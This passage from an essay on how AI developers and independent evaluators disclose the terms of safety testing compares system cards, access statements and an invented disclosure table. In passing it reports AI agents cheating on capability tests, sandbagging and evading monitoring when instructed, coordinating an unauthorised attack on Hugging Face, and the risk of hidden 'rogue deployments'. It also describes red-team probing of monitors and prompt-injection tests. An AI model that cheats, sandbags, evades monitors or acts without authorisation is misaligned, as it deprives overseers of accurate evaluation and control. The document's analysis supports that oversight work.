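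Quarterly reports make sense for evaluators who stay inside a company, but hardly for a two-week test of a single model. The rules on editorial control and material redactions are useful in both cases and would add only a few lines to a short report.

### Who decides what stays secret

In guidance published by ISED, the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to be as transparent as possible by default and to disclose their relationship with the developer. It makes exceptions for some test questions and for details that would enable misuse, such as successful ways around a model's safeguards.

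The institute also suggests alternatives to full publication. An evaluator can explain how it built and checked a dangerous dataset instead of publishing it, and perhaps add harmless invented examples. It can give trusted bodies such as governments more than the public, and give the developer the full details of any vulnerability. Nearly everything on the institute's list of things to withhold concerns the contents of the test, so dates, payment and redaction rights would fall under its default of openness.

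The Frontier Model Forum's report is more cautious. It describes practices that member companies use or are considering, and does not set a standard. It lists independent judgement as a feature of a good assessment, but warns that exact replication may be infeasible where it would reveal sensitive information or depend on a company's intellectual property. That warning is fair for test methods, but it doesn't justify withholding who paid for the test.

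OpenAI's position has become more specific. The reporting list in its May 2026 playbook is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns" and does not mention payment or publication rights. In September, according to Reuters, OpenAI added that developers and evaluators should agree on scope and access before testing and disclose methods and conflicts of interest. It also said that evaluators should control their findings, though developers could protect sensitive information.

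All three accept that some details must stay secret. They differ more over who decides and on what grounds. The Canadian guidance leaves the decision to the evaluator, who has to ask whether publication would cause harm or spoil the test. OpenAI's "confidentiality concerns" could include anything the contract defines as confidential, and the developer often writes the contract. The Canadian approach is better for access terms and contract terms, because if publishing a detail would cause no harm, keeping it secret needs some other justification.

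### Whether compulsory disclosure would reduce access

Developers mostly give outside evaluators access voluntarily, so a duty to disclose the terms could reduce that access. Charnock and colleagues accept that fuller reporting may make developers less willing to take part. The companies' fears that embedded evaluators will take proprietary information to rivals, reported by Reuters, also seem genuine. The measures under discussion include having employees watch evaluators work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

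Supporters of disclosure usually argue that a developer can publish the terms without the findings, since a fixed fee or an approval right reveals no more about the model than the length of the test does. Such a disclosure would fall between the bare statement and the summary report in Charnock and colleagues' scheme. OpenAI has already accepted something similar. When METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident there, the company could redact non-public information but not the agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms.

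This reply deals well with the worry about secrets. It is less convincing about access, because the terms themselves can be embarrassing. A developer that planned to give an evaluator three days might cancel the test to avoid publishing that number. Readers can also infer findings from the terms. If a developer discloses a four-week test and no result ever appears, readers will suspect, perhaps unfairly, that the findings were bad.

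It is unknown how often developers would withdraw from outside testing, a possibility that Charnock and colleagues raise without estimating its frequency. A well-designed disclosure duty would reduce the temptation by applying to all large developers and requiring those without external tests to say so, because cancelling a short test would then look bad too. Some useful tests might still disappear, and a short private test can help a developer fix a problem even if the public learns nothing from it. That loss seems less harmful than a record in which nobody can tell a three-day test from a thorough one. The case for compulsory publication of detailed findings is less clear, because it carries more of the risks that developers fear.

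### A complete entry

The following entry is invented. It expands the earlier one for Larkspur 3 and could appear in the developer's system card.

| Item | Harrow Biosecurity | Tern Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tested | Help with biological weapons | Loss of control |
| Who designed the test | Harrow | Tern |
| Model version | Release checkpoint, 27 February 2026 | Checkpoint of 13 February 2026; we trained the model for two more weeks |
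| Safeguards | Helpful-only version with all filters off, and release version with filters on | Normal refusal training and filters |
| Access | Outputs and chain of thought; no weights or fine-tuning | Outputs only |
| Information | System prompt, list of filters and results of our own biology tests; we declined a request for details of our training data | System prompt |
| Dates | 2–27 March 2026 (20 business days), both versions throughout | 16–20 February 2026 (5 business days) |
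| Computing budget | 10 million tokens per attempt; Harrow did not reach the rate limit | 1 million tokens per attempt; Tern reached the rate limit on two days |
| Engineering help | One of our engineers helped to set up the harness | None |
| Result | One attempt at each of 300 tasks with the helpful-only version; no answer would give a novice usable help | Ten attempts at each of 12 tasks; the model never tried to evade monitoring |
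| Payment | Fixed fee of $240,000, about 10% of Harrow's yearly income | No fee; free use of the model for the test |
| Other ties | One tester worked for us until 2024 | None declared |
| Confidentiality | Covers our trade secrets and security measures, but nothing in this table | Same |
| Review before publication | We had 10 business days to comment and no right of approval | Same |
| Permitted redactions | Security, trade secrets, legal privilege and third parties' confidential information | Same |
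| Redactions made | One passage on how a safety filter works; Harrow says its conclusion does not depend on it | None so far |
| Right to block findings | None | None |
| Legal protection | We will not sue Harrow or close its accounts over testing within the agreed scope | Same |
| Evaluator's own report | Published on 20 April 2026 | Tern plans to publish in June 2026 |

> These are all the external tests of Larkspur 3 for catastrophic risks that began before its release on 4 May 2026. We ended none of them early. No external evaluator tested for cyberattacks. The Calder Group asked for access to do so, but we declined because we did not have enough staff to support a third team. Harrow and Tern have each confirmed that their column is accurate.

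## What developers' system cards disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic name external evaluators in their system cards, but a result can appear there without most of the terms of the test. The invented entry for Larkspur 3 gives the terms of each test next to its result, so anyone who quotes the result has at least seen the terms.

The table covers one passage from each of three 2026 system cards, taken from where the developer describes its testing: OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card*. "Not stated" means that the term is missing from that passage, though the developer may give it elsewhere in the card.

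| Card and passage | Evaluator | Version and safeguards | Depth of access | Time | Publication terms | Evaluator's own report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, external test of prompt injection | Gray Swan | "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None named |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, summary of the risk from automated AI research | "AI safety researchers at METR" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None named |
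| Grok 4.20, scope of the safety assessment | None named | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None named |

### What OpenAI's card adds to the name

Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems resist attacks, tried to mislead GPT-6 Astra with indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its own collection. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed, compared with 27.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

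The number of attempts changes what the result means. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, a failure rate of about 0.2% per query. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, which is the figure to compare with Gray Swan's 8.5%. The remaining difference suggests that Gray Swan's attacks were harder to resist than OpenAI's, which is a good argument for outside testing.

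The phrase "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" is less helpful because it leaves out which safeguards were on and whether OpenAI changed the model before release. OpenAI is more exact about its own tests in the same card. For example, it explains that it ran its jailbreak tests on the main model without the production safeguards, and that it built two of its alignment tests after Astra had finished training. It also warns that figures for older models may come from later versions, so the 27.0% may not describe GPT-5.6 Sol as it was at launch. OpenAI could have explained Gray Swan's checkpoint just as clearly in a sentence or two.

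The card's table of contents lists separate sections for the UK AI Security Institute's tests of alignment (whether the model behaves as intended), the institute's tests of monitorability (whether people can detect misbehaviour, for example by reading the model's chain of thought), and Apollo Research's tests of alignment. This avoids a common fault, because readers are less likely to assume that one evaluator had the access given to another.

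Apollo's section is less than a page long. MindStudio, a software company, reported on its blog that Apollo had roughly three days; the EU code gives 20 business days as an example. The short window is a particular concern because Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught when OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it asked for such behaviour, and it judges Astra better aligned overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, an evaluator cannot rule out deliberate underperformance by such a model from its chain of thought alone, and three days leave little time for other methods.

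### What Anthropic's cards add

In its summary for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk from automated AI research as low and adds that METR's testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment". Anthropic names the evaluator and the risk, which is more than some developers disclose. But a weak test would also produce such findings, so readers need to know whether METR had enough access to reach a different conclusion.

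*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and an organisation called Frontier Design tested "the underlying model" before release. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a separate section of the system card for METR's report on the model's capabilities.

"The underlying model" is ambiguous here. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable blocks most biology research tasks and high-risk cybersecurity tasks, and Anthropic then answers with an older model, Opus 5 for biology or Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. An evaluator who tested Fable for help with biological weapons might therefore have graded many answers that Opus 5 wrote. The result would still be informative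 about the product but would reveal little about the new model's knowledge of biology. For products that switch models this way, an entry should state whether the evaluator's version did so and how often during the test.

In July 2026, Anthropic put external testing in its own numbered section near the front of the Claude Opus 5 system card, ahead of the risk evaluations. If a developer keeps such a section in the same place in every card, readers can more easily compare it with the previous model's and notice when an evaluator is no longer listed.

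### xAI and Meta

xAI introduces its Grok 4.20 card by describing what "we" assess. The list covers malicious use, loss of control, and the model's abilities in weapons-related science, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. The introduction mentions no external evaluator. A developer may have no outside tests to report, but if it leaves the subject out, readers cannot distinguish that case from one in which outsiders tested the model and the developer did not mention them. One sentence would settle the matter, and California now requires a summary of evaluators' involvement from large developers anyway.

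In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi compares OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 with newer ones, including those for Meta's Muse Spark, and finds external evaluations much more explicit in the newer group. Samadi is judging how visibly companies present evaluations, and a company can feature an outside test prominently without disclosing how long it lasted.

### Why some terms seldom appear beside the result

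Developers most readily disclose the evaluators' names and the risks they tested. Developers often describe the model version and safeguards vaguely. The length of the test and the publication terms are the hardest to find.

Some system cards lack links to evaluators' reports because the reports came out later. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which gives the dates of its access, came out on 2 December, 15 days after OpenAI released the model and its card. But developers can add links to a card after release. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card on three days in September 2026 to clarify its alignment tests, correct results that a misconfiguration had affected and add appendices on other products, and it recorded each change in a log at the top. Adding a link would take far less work than any of those changes.

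Publication terms may be missing from system cards because developers describe them elsewhere. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published the day before the GPT-6.2 card, sets out protocols for the company's four embedded evaluators, with headings for dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication periods. This description of the programme is useful, but readers of a system card also need to know whether the evaluator it names worked under those protocols or under an ordinary contract, which a cross-reference in the card would be enough to show.

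Developers and evaluators also have more reason to mention safeguards when a result is alarming. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test, said it had tested versions without the public product's guardrails against cyberattacks. Without that detail, readers would have thought that any customer could do the same. When a result is reassuring, readers have just as much need to know that the safeguards were on.

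### Google and the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

OpenAI and Anthropic usually name the evaluator, but the name is the item critics have most often found missing from Google's documents. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues noted the practice of mentioning outside assessments without naming the assessors. This practice had already led to a public dispute over whether Google had broken an international promise.

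In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing the risks of their models. The commitments set no deadline for this explanation and do not require companies to name the outsiders or describe their access. The companies also promised to be publicly transparent about how they manage risk, but they may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets.

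Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, and one of its executives explained the absence by calling the release experimental. On 2 April, according to Fortune (2025), Google DeepMind said in response to questions that the model had gone through "pre-release testing" and that a card was "forthcoming". The statement listed "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" but no external ones. A week later, Google still had not published the card.

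Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. Google wrote in it that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available, and that it would regularly publish additional reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called the card meagre. Fortune reports that he also worried that Google's plan to publish a fuller report only "once per model family" might mean no separate results for versions fine-tuned for uses such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the model they came from.

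Meta and OpenAI also disclosed little that month. Fortune found Meta's card for Llama 4 similar in length and detail to Google's, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider that a frontier model.

On 28 April, Google added fuller test results and mentioned "third-party external testers", without naming them. By 9 May, Google had removed the promise of additional dangerous-capability reports from the card's introduction and written instead that it might update its cards "from time-to-time".

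In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. The parliamentarians objected that Google had released a model without details of its safety testing, and had not disclosed who the external testers were or whether the British government's institute was one of them. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, published their open letter.

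Google told TIME magazine that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the institute and other third parties. It named three of the outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but acknowledged that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release.

The complaint about lateness is hard to prove from the Seoul text because it sets no deadline. It has more force as an argument about purpose, since an explanation published weeks after millions of people can use a model does not help them decide whether to trust it at launch. The complaint about the testers is stronger. Google had promised to explain how outsiders were involved, but disclosed only that there were "third-party external testers". A company could correctly reply that the text does not require names, but Google had not given much other explanation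 of the testers' role.

Google's answer also shows why a disclosure should include dates. Google accurately said that the institute had checked its models, but readers could easily have assumed that the check came before the release. Only the follow-up about timing revealed that the test came too late to influence the decision to launch.

### Whether Google now names its testers

Google has since named some testers, though not always in the documents that report their findings. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, its announcement mentioned early access for the UK institute and assessments by Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode. But a commenter on Mowshowitz's blog, discussing the model's safety documents, complained that the external testing institutions "are not named". Samadi notes that Google spreads its safety claims for Gemini 3 Pro across a model card, a separate safety report and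 a supplement on methods. The safety report, *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), covers four areas of severe risk and takes an exploratory approach to a fifth, misalignment. The list of names in the launch announcement does not show which organisation tested for which of these risks.

The British AI minister announced that the institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for involving external parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves the company broad discretion.

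A developer can have good reasons to leave out an evaluator's name. A small evaluator may not want the public to treat its work as an endorsement, a government body may not want to reveal which threats it studies, and people who test for weapons risks may fear harassment. These reasons do not fit the testers of Gemini 3 very well, since Google named several of them in its own publicity. When an evaluator does need anonymity, the developer can still describe the type of organisation, give the reason for withholding the name, and report the test dates, the model version and the access provided.

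The comment on Mowshowitz's blog gives a practical reason to name testers. Because people would know whom to ask, a named tester could confirm the basic facts on release day and say that it had found nothing alarming, even if its careful report needed more time.

OpenAI has relied on unnamed testers too. When the UK institute could not verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards, OpenAI said its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). In such campaigns, outsiders try to break the safeguards. OpenAI's claim may well be correct, but readers cannot ask unnamed testers to confirm it, so Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word.

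### Signs of an inadequate entry

Suppose the developer of Larkspur 3 had replaced its long entry with this sentence:

> External experts tested Larkspur 3 extensively before release and found no significant biological risk.

The collective phrase "external experts" is the easiest fault to spot. It could refer to Harrow Biosecurity's team, to three consultants who spent an afternoon with the model, or even to people who helped write the test but never ran it. For example, Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic and SecureBio jointly developed some of the virology tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such help can greatly improve a test, but it does not mean that the organisation checked the result. An adequate entry names the organisation and describes what it did.

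The sentence also has no dates. "Before release" could mean a month that ended well before the launch decision or the last two days before the announcement, and readers can't tell from "extensively" how many working days the testing lasted. If the entry gives one period for several evaluators, the drafter should list each evaluator's period separately.

The name "Larkspur 3" does not identify a checkpoint or its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute reported that the final rounds of safety evaluations for Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the same version that Anthropic released. Readers can look for statements like this, although "final rounds" implies that earlier rounds may have used other versions. A card that describes a test of "the model" is especially ambiguous when the developer sells that model in several configurations.

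Finally, the sentence doesn't link to anything the evaluator wrote, so the reader has to rely on the developer's paraphrase. "No significant biological risk" might be the evaluator's conclusion, or it might be the developer's summary of a report that listed several worrying results and judged them tolerable. A link to the developer's blog post about the test does not solve this. If the evaluator's report isn't ready, the entry should give the expected date, and if there will be no report, it should say why.

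If a developer will fix only one of these faults, adding a link to the evaluator's report is usually the most useful fix, because the report may also give the name, the dates and the checkpoint.

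## What evaluators say about their own access

When an evaluator publishes its own report, it often includes an access statement, a passage that sets out the terms it worked under. This statement can be better evidence than the developer's account. The evaluator knows what it received, has less to gain from making a short test look thorough, and can mention requests the developer refused.

Still, an evaluator doesn't know everything about its own access. If it works through an API, it usually has to trust the developer about which checkpoint it is testing, and it can't list documents it doesn't know exist. It can also forget to report a detail. After METR published its GPT-5 report in August 2025, Lucas Sato of METR wrote in an online comment that the tested version was gpt-5-thinking. He agreed that it would be good to specify this and noted that OpenAI's system card was clearer on the point.

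The contract is usually a more serious limit, because it may give the developer the right to review the passage that describes the contract's terms. Readers can start by checking whether the developer was involved. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations and labels 12 of them "Partnership" and the other three, all of DeepSeek or Qwen models, "No company involvement". An evaluator that works without the company gets no inside information, but it also has no contract with the developer that could force it to remove a sentence.

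### METR's statements from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol

METR evaluated several OpenAI models in less than a year, so readers can follow how both the terms and METR's reporting of them changed.

| | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | gpt-5-thinking, as Sato later specified | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version |
| Chain of thought | METR used AI to review the model's reasoning | Raw chain of thought through the API |
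| Developer's assurances | Answers to an "assurance checklist" | Updated answers about key claims in a questionnaire |
| Effect of OpenAI's review, according to METR | None on conclusions or tone | None on conclusions, takeaways or tone |

The assurance checklist was new with GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Such questions can cover what testing cannot. For example, an evaluator cannot tell from a model's chain of thought whether the developer trained the model to write harmless-looking reasoning. The evaluator has to ask the developer, and the evaluator's conclusion then depends partly on the answer being true.

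In another comment, Sato listed what METR had redacted from the exchange: details and specific wording of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on 1 August, six days before it published. He stressed that no redaction affected METR's conclusions. That may well be right, but the wording of an assurance matters, because a developer that writes "we did not train the reasoning to look harmless" has promised more than one that writes "we are not aware of having done so". A list of redactions is also more useful in the report than in a comment, because many readers will never open the comment.

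METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max opens with a note on independence. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text because METR had received sensitive information. METR judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement, with no risk-critical changes to "affordances, architectures or training incentives". A model's architecture and training incentives are hard to observe by sending it questions, so this judgement presumably rested partly on what OpenAI told METR.

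The note in the GPT-5.6 Sol report has the same wording, and METR explains in its footnote how the approval worked. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review was for confidentiality and intellectual property, and METR made no changes it considered problematic. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on information that was already public. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

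A disclosure should state both the informal understanding, which describes what happened this time, and the legal right, which describes what could have happened if the evaluator had found something worse. METR stated both. OpenAI approved some unflattering material, including METR's statement that Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. This is mild evidence that the understanding held, but it does not show what OpenAI would have done with a finding that threatened the launch.

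The weakest part of METR's reporting on Sol is still the missing length of the test.

### The GPT-5.6 Sol test from both sides

OpenAI released the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June, along with a limited preview of the model for a small group of partners. METR published its account the same day, before most people could use the model.

The card introduces three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, but METR reports only on Sol, so applying its findings to the cheaper models would require further evidence. The card also has separate headings for the UK AI Security Institute's tests of alignment and monitorability and for Apollo Research's test for sandbagging. METR doesn't mention these tests and may have had no part in them. The card is the better source for a list of who tested the model.

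For METR's own terms, much depends on whether METR could know each one first-hand.

| Term | METR's account | What METR could confirm by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Final checkpoint and "railfree" version | How each version behaved, but probably not whether OpenAI released that checkpoint |
| Chain of thought | Raw, through the API | That it received reasoning text, but probably not that the text was complete |
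| Information | Harness guide, questionnaire answers, benchmark scores and internal incidents | What it received, but not what OpenAI left out |
| Time | No dates or number of days | When its access began and ended |
| Approval | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text | The contract and the review |
| Effect of the review | No changes to conclusions, takeaways or tone | Which edits it made and why |

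OpenAI could and should state most of these terms too, so that readers can check the two accounts against each other. If METR wrote "final checkpoint" and OpenAI wrote that it had trained the model for another week, readers would know to ask about the discrepancy. OpenAI's word on the effect of the review is weak evidence, though, because the company would be judging whether its own edits were harmless.

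METR also disclosed how far its main conclusion depended on OpenAI. Besides the two estimates of task length that counted cheating attempts differently, METR produced a third that discarded them. The third estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR considered none of the three robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. A reader who saw only the conclusion would take it for an independent measurement.

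### Four companies in one report

In May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which assessed the risk that AI agents inside AI companies might deliberately cause harm. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how each company used them. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026), which advised METR on the agreements, says the pilot included company-specific private reports.

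The companies had less control over this text than OpenAI had over the report on Sol. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement, explains that participants could approve which non-public evidence METR used after they received their private reports. They had "no approval rights over the final report", according to the commentary *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. A company could therefore keep evidence out of the public version but could not veto the conclusion drawn from it. This is much better than a right to approve the whole text, but readers still cannot check a conclusion when a company has withheld the evidence for it, so the evaluator needs to mark where this happened.

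METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company. METR says its depth of access and breadth of analysis let it state this without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

METR could still vouch for some of the report's evidence more fully than the rest. It measured how well the models performed on four benchmarks without writing out their reasoning. But it relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible, and it learned of some incidents only because companies reported them privately. METR lists these kinds of evidence separately, a practice other evaluators could easily copy. Because the report covers four companies, readers also need to know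 whether each gave the same access. Otherwise they may assume the least open company was as open as the others.

METR also reviews risk reports that developers write about themselves. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's review of part of an Anthropic report, states that METR received a draft of an internal review and replies to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark wherever non-public evidence had informed its conclusions. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in the report, but the report relied substantially on non-public evidence. This kind of access lets an evaluator judge whether a company's argument holds up, which is useful but different from testing the model.

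### Three weeks inside Anthropic

The Frontier Risk Report is based partly on three weeks of testing by one METR researcher at Anthropic, who examined the software that monitors the company's internal AI agents. METR published the results on 26 March 2026, according to its *Featured Research*. Charnock and colleagues call the testing the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

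The researcher played a misbehaving agent and found several weaknesses Anthropic had not known about. METR described one of them as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence for embedded access, because an equally skilled remote evaluator might have missed that weakness even with more time.

The assessment also covered only some of the monitoring systems, and Charnock and colleagues found nothing in METR's account about what happens after a monitor raises an alarm. Detecting an incident does little good if nobody reads the alert in time, so the test could not show whether Anthropic would have stopped a real incident.

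The test made the monitoring look weaker than it might be in practice, because nobody monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR believes Anthropic's monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had covered those as well, and it concluded that current models would find the monitoring very hard to defeat. This condition is a reason to discount an unfavorable result, whereas access terms usually cast doubt on favorable ones. A developer would be justified in insisting that such a condition be reported next to the result.

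### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) contains one of the most detailed access statements to date.

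Three people did the work. They had planned two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions and noted gaps in the data.

| Visit in 2026 | Agent transcripts available | Rate limit, tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 | 40 million |
| 5–6 August | The same set | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | A further, overlapping set of 1,196 | 400 million |

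The extra visits gave METR better evidence. OpenAI had assembled the first set by searching for signs of the intrusion, which made it a poor basis for estimating how many agents joined the attack, since agents that stayed out were less likely to be included. The later set covered agents that had used the main message board, whether or not they attacked anything. METR substantially expanded and revised its report after each return. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the report would have been weaker, and readers might not have known what it lacked.

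METR checked whether its data was complete by taking a random sample of 100 messages and looking in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of that activity. Few access statements include a check like this, which lets an evaluator estimate how much of the relevant activity the transcripts cover instead of only saying that OpenAI provided them.

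Other limits were harder to get around. The investigators could not query the internal research model mainly responsible for the behaviour, so they could not rerun the behaviour under different conditions. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure, but they could request more datasets, and OpenAI supplied several. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

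According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation of such an incident would include running every model involved, reading complete transcripts or recreating the environment, interviewing staff, and searching the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, METR interviewed staff and had access to most of the transcripts and one of the two known models. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

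OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. The parties agreed on seven questions, one of which METR added at OpenAI's request. Several important subjects were out of scope:

- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, and how far the security breach extended
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate

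Listing these exclusions prevents readers from treating METR's silence as approval. OpenAI writes in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment "informed its own analysis". That is accurate, but METR did not see the report before publication, and checking its claims was out of scope. Someone who read only OpenAI's sentence could easily assume METR had endorsed the rest of the report.

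Because time was short and the transcripts were long, the investigators delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. It saw no specific case of lying but could not rule it out. OpenAI provided about $400,000 in free API credits for this work and paid no fee. The credits also made METR more likely to use a model that was itself under investigation, which is another reason to disclose them.

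The redaction terms were more generous than a plain right of approval. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the agreed outline of scope and terms. It limited METR to 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report had more than 100. METR paraphrased others and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets, so readers can tell which words are the agents' own. According to the report's first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

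OpenAI also gave feedback beyond redactions, and METR made edits to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. It had reported no change of tone for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also acknowledged a pressure that did not come from a contract. It depends on good relations with developers, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. These concerns influenced its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. Some readers will trust the report less after this admission, although other evaluators in the same position face the same pressure and most access statements don't disclose it.

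### Reports by other evaluators

In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio says that Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and correctly answered 99% of safe ones. It adds that the best models refuse over 90% of high-risk prompts by combining safeguards inside the model with others around it. The 66% is a disappointing result for the product if SecureBio tested Sol with every safeguard on, but if the outer filters were off, it measures only the model itself, and the product may do much better. SecureBio gives its full methodology in a separate technical report, but many people will read only the summary, which should therefore state the configuration in the same sentence as the 66%.

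Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Apollo Research had early access to Sol and found that statements about being tested appeared far less often in its reasoning than in GPT-5.5's. Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised them without writing this down. An evaluator who could see only the chain of thought would struggle to tell which. The model's activations might show recognition that the text does not, so it would help to know whether Apollo could examine them too.

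The UK AI Security Institute has published some results jointly with OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues cite one such publication for the finding that OpenAI's Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without a chain of thought, and better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. Joint publication spares readers from reconciling two accounts, but it leaves them without a separate one that could have contradicted the developer. A joint report should therefore state who designed the tests and who had the final say over the text. The finding also affects how to read access statements, because "raw chain of thought", a valuable item in METR's list for GPT-5.6 Sol, may be less useful for a model that can do more of its work without writing anything down.

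### Conclusions that evaluators could not reach

When an evaluator reports that it cannot answer a question, the right fix depends on the cause. METR had no robust estimate of the length of tasks that Sol could complete, because the model cheated so often. A longer test with the same tasks would probably have produced more cheating. Access was not the main obstacle, and better tasks might have helped.

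METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's misbehaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. Transformer was less convinced, and pointed out how much of a brief summary METR had devoted to reassurance. METR warned that the argument might not hold for later models, because if they misbehaved less, they might be either better aligned or better at avoiding detection. METR thought an ordinary pre-release test could not determine which, because doing so "requires deep access to internal systems".

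The UK institute had a similar problem with GPT-5.5, when a configuration error kept it from verifying the final safeguards. This problem was smaller and easier to fix, since a working version and a few more days might have been enough. Developers should quote statements like these in full. A system card that reported only that METR found OpenAI's monitoring "reassuring" would present an unanswered question as a favorable finding.

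### How Anthropic and OpenAI have carried out their pledges

One of the two visits in 2026 was a pilot, and the other was a response to an emergency. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues describe Amodei's pledge as a commitment to an ongoing arrangement.

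Anthropic brought in six people from METR in October, up from one in March, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Anthropic has published the broad limits on what METR can see. OpenAI has published its protocols for embedded evaluators, and Apollo has described its own terms with OpenAI. Apollo's account is especially useful because Apollo has to work within those terms.

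Apollo's restriction on using conversations with employees would have affected the Hugging Face investigation, because the investigators relied on interviews to understand their data. METR attributed claims it had not checked, using phrases such as "OpenAI stated". Apollo could not rely on attribution alone for what employees told it.

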